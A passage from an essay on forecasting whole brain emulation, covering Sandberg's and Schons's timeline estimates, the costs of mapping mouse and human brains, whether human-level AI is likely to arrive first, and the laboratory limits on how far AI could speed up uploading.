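Sandberg calls the step from a scan to a working model "the hardest part to estimate". Scientists can't estimate it from how long similar projects took, because they won't know which projects were similar until they have discovered what sort of problem this is, and by then they will have solved much of it. Sandberg's forecasting model therefore draws the length of this step at random from a broad range, and he says that the forecasting model as a whole largely combines his own guesses.

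The worm best illustrates the difference. According to Schons, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm has only 302, and its wiring has been public since 1986. A forecaster who looked only at computing and wiring would have expected a worm emulation by about 1990, but the median neuroscientist now expects one in 2045.

Schons argues that the worm is an unfair test because it is so hard to measure. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second while it crawls, and no current software can follow its body through all the shapes it makes. Worm emulation may therefore be held back mostly by a lack of data, and the rate at which researchers can record neurons has been rising. In the 1980s electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Microscopes can now record a million cells about 20 times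 a second, or 20 million measurements a second. The rate has doubled slightly more than 14 times in about 40 years, or once every 2.8 years. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse and about 17 trillion in a human. If the trend continued, researchers would reach the rate needed for a mouse in about 26 years and for a human in about 55.

But extending this trend assumes that some method will work. Light microscopes can image only a region a few millimetres wide, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, so more of the same equipment won't record a whole human brain. Schons expects whole-brain recording to remain infeasible for now in any brain larger than a cubic millimetre. He hopes researchers will learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which they can study in dead tissue, but he calls this approach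 speculative. The 55-year projection is too long if the approach works, and too short if it fails and nobody finds a way to record deep inside a living brain.

Ignorance about the brain makes predicted dates less certain as well as later. In about a third of Sandberg's successful futures, neuroscience was the last requirement to arrive. He points out that the breakthrough could then come suddenly, after decades of no apparent progress. By that time, computers might be cheap enough to run a great many uploads at once. A critic who says that nobody knows how the brain stores a personality has equally good reason to distrust a forecast of 2045 and a confident forecast of 2145.

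### What it costs to map a brain

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses. Schons describes a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on what this would take. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, producing about 500 petabytes of images, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. The imaging would cost $200–300 million. People would then have to check the software's tracing of each neuron for places where it had split one cell or merged two, which would cost another $7–21 billion.

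Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. His reason is that three techniques have improved:

- In expansion microscopy, technicians soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show structures that once required electron microscopes.
- E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, labels neurons with combinations of proteins that give each one its own colour, which makes them easier to tell apart.
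- Google's PATHFINDER software rejects implausible tracings automatically, and reduces the work of human checkers about eightyfold.

If PATHFINDER's saving applied to all of the checking in Wellcome's estimate, the cost of that work would fall from $7–21 billion to about $90–260 million. Adding Wellcome's figure for imaging would bring the total to roughly $300–560 million. This agrees with Schons's more cautious estimate later in the same essay, which puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions. The $100 million figure therefore requires cheaper imaging as well as cheaper checking. Both are projections, and other researchers expect to wait longer. The McGovern Institute reports estimates of another 10 to 15 years for a mouse map. The US National Institutes of Health started a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse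 brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Schons multiplies the cost of the mouse map by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one. Yet he expects the entire first human emulation to cost tens of billions, which makes sense only if mapping becomes much cheaper than with today's equipment.

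Imaging time grows even faster than the number of neurons, because it depends on the brain's volume. On Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a human brain has between 2,200 and 3,600 times the volume of a mouse brain. Wellcome's plan for the mouse needed 100 microscope-years. At the same speed, a human brain would need between 220,000 and 360,000, so finishing in five years would take at least 43,000 microscopes. The images would fill more than a zettabyte, which is a billion terabytes. Faster microscopes would reduce the number needed, but the project would still be on the scale of a large industry.

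These prices cover only the wiring. If an emulation also needs receptors and neuropeptides, as the evidence from worms and flies suggests, the scan must record them too. Expansion microscopy helps because technicians can stain the swollen tissue to show particular proteins, which electron microscopes can't easily distinguish. But if technicians could label, say, five kinds of molecule at a time and an emulation needed 200, they would have to stain and image the whole brain 40 times. Schons mentions a need for hundreds of molecular labels as one of the discoveries that could upset his dates.

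Combining a map with recordings from the same animal costs even more. Since 2019, researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus have spent more than $10 million on a single larval zebrafish. They recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it was alive and then scanned its brain. Nobody can yet do the same for a whole mouse brain at any price.

### Whether advanced AI would come first

In 1994 Hanson thought uploads might well arrive before artificial intelligence, but many people now expect AI to come first. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest and finds "essentially no overlap" between that timeline and forecasts of human-level AI.

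Forecasts of AI vary nearly as much as forecasts of uploading. In July 2026, the forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for AI experts and 2047 for people with excellent forecasting records. Its standard is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Both medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

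If the Metaculus forecast is right, general AI will arrive about 15 years before even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. If the experts' median for AI is right, the two could arrive at almost the same time, provided that emulation meets Schons's date. But if the neuroscientists' median for emulation is right, even AI that arrives on the experts' later date would come 75 years before a human emulation. Uploads would probably arrive first only if AI progress slowed a good deal and brain research went unusually well, which is possible but a poor basis for a plan.

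The difference in effort makes it even less likely that emulation will produce superintelligence before AI does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. A government could close this gap by funding emulation on the same scale, but neuroscientists would still have to find out which molecules matter.

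Even Kurzweil expects human-level AI to come first, by about ten years. Schons began working on the subject because he hoped that copying human thought into AI systems would make them behave more in line with human values. AI has since developed so quickly that he is less certain of this, and he now emphasises what brain models could do for medicine and neuroscience.

### What AI could and could not speed up

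If advanced AI comes first, it might help to build uploads. Kurzweil's schedule depends on something like this, and the possibility is the strongest reason to doubt a date as late as 2125. The median neuroscientist may not have imagined millions of AIs doing research on the problem.

AI already helps trace neurons, and further progress could make human checking unnecessary. AI could also fit models to data, design experiments and look for the rules by which synapses change. These tasks are all done on a computer, and better AI could shorten some of them from years to days.

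AI would speed up laboratory work less than analysis. Schons calls brain emulation "fundamentally not a digital process", because chemistry and physics set the pace of its slowest steps. A fixative has to soak into the tissue, and a polymer takes hours to set and swell. More robots could process many pieces of brain at once, but they couldn't make the chemistry in each piece much faster. Suppose an emulation programme would take 20 years, with 15 years of analysis and five years of laboratory steps that must happen in order. Even infinitely fast AI would only cut the programme to five years.

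Experiments on learning are also limited by the speed of biological processes. To find out how a synapse changes over a month, a researcher normally has to wait a month. Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before researchers can test them. Detailed molecular simulations might replace some of these experiments, but researchers would first have to check the simulations against real cells.

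Animal tests could be the slowest of all. An emulated mouse might run at ten times normal speed, but engineers would need a year of data from living mice to check whether it still behaves like a mouse after a year. They could run many such studies at once and use old records, which would help with common behaviour. But if the first studies showed that the scan had missed an important molecule, the engineers would have to scan new brains and start the year again. Testing whether a human upload ages normally would take decades.

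*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that uploading could arrive several years after human-level AI, but probably not within several months. The lower limit is convincing if engineers have to scan brains by slicing them up, since preparing and scanning a human brain, testing the method on mice and collecting data on how neurons change would each take months. The upper figure is more of a guess, because it assumes that AI can solve the scientific problems quickly. The worm shows how long those problems can last even when everything else seems ready. A superintelligence might also find a scanning method nobody has thought of, which would make even the lower limit wrong.

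### Which predictions depend on uploading

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI doesn't depend on uploading. In 2005 he expected AI developers to learn a great deal from studying the brain, but they have since built powerful systems with little help from neuroscience. His date of 2045 for the singularity doesn't depend on uploading either, if machines can design better machines without uploads. The objections to uploading therefore don't rule out a singularity in 2045, though that date could be far too early even if they all fail.

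Hanson's prediction of an economy run by uploads depends on uploads being possible and on their arriving before AI systems that can do most jobs more cheaply. If such systems already exist when the first upload is made, employers will have little reason to make a million copies of it. A predicted date for human emulation therefore doesn't tell us when Hanson's economy will arrive, and it might never arrive even if uploading works perfectly.

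The hope of living forever as software depends most on uploading. Suppose the 40-year-old woman made her plans in 2026. On Schons's optimistic date, she would be in her early sixties when the first human emulation ran, but it would emulate a generic brain, not hers. She would be 78 in 2064, Sandberg's median, and 139 in 2125. She might live until 2125 if researchers found a way to slow ageing, which doesn't require copying a brain.

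She could also have her brain preserved when she died. A 50-year delay would then matter much less to her than whether the preserved tissue still held her memories and temperament. The delay might give engineers time to learn how to read them, but the duplication argument would apply to an upload of her in 2125 just as it would to one in 2045.
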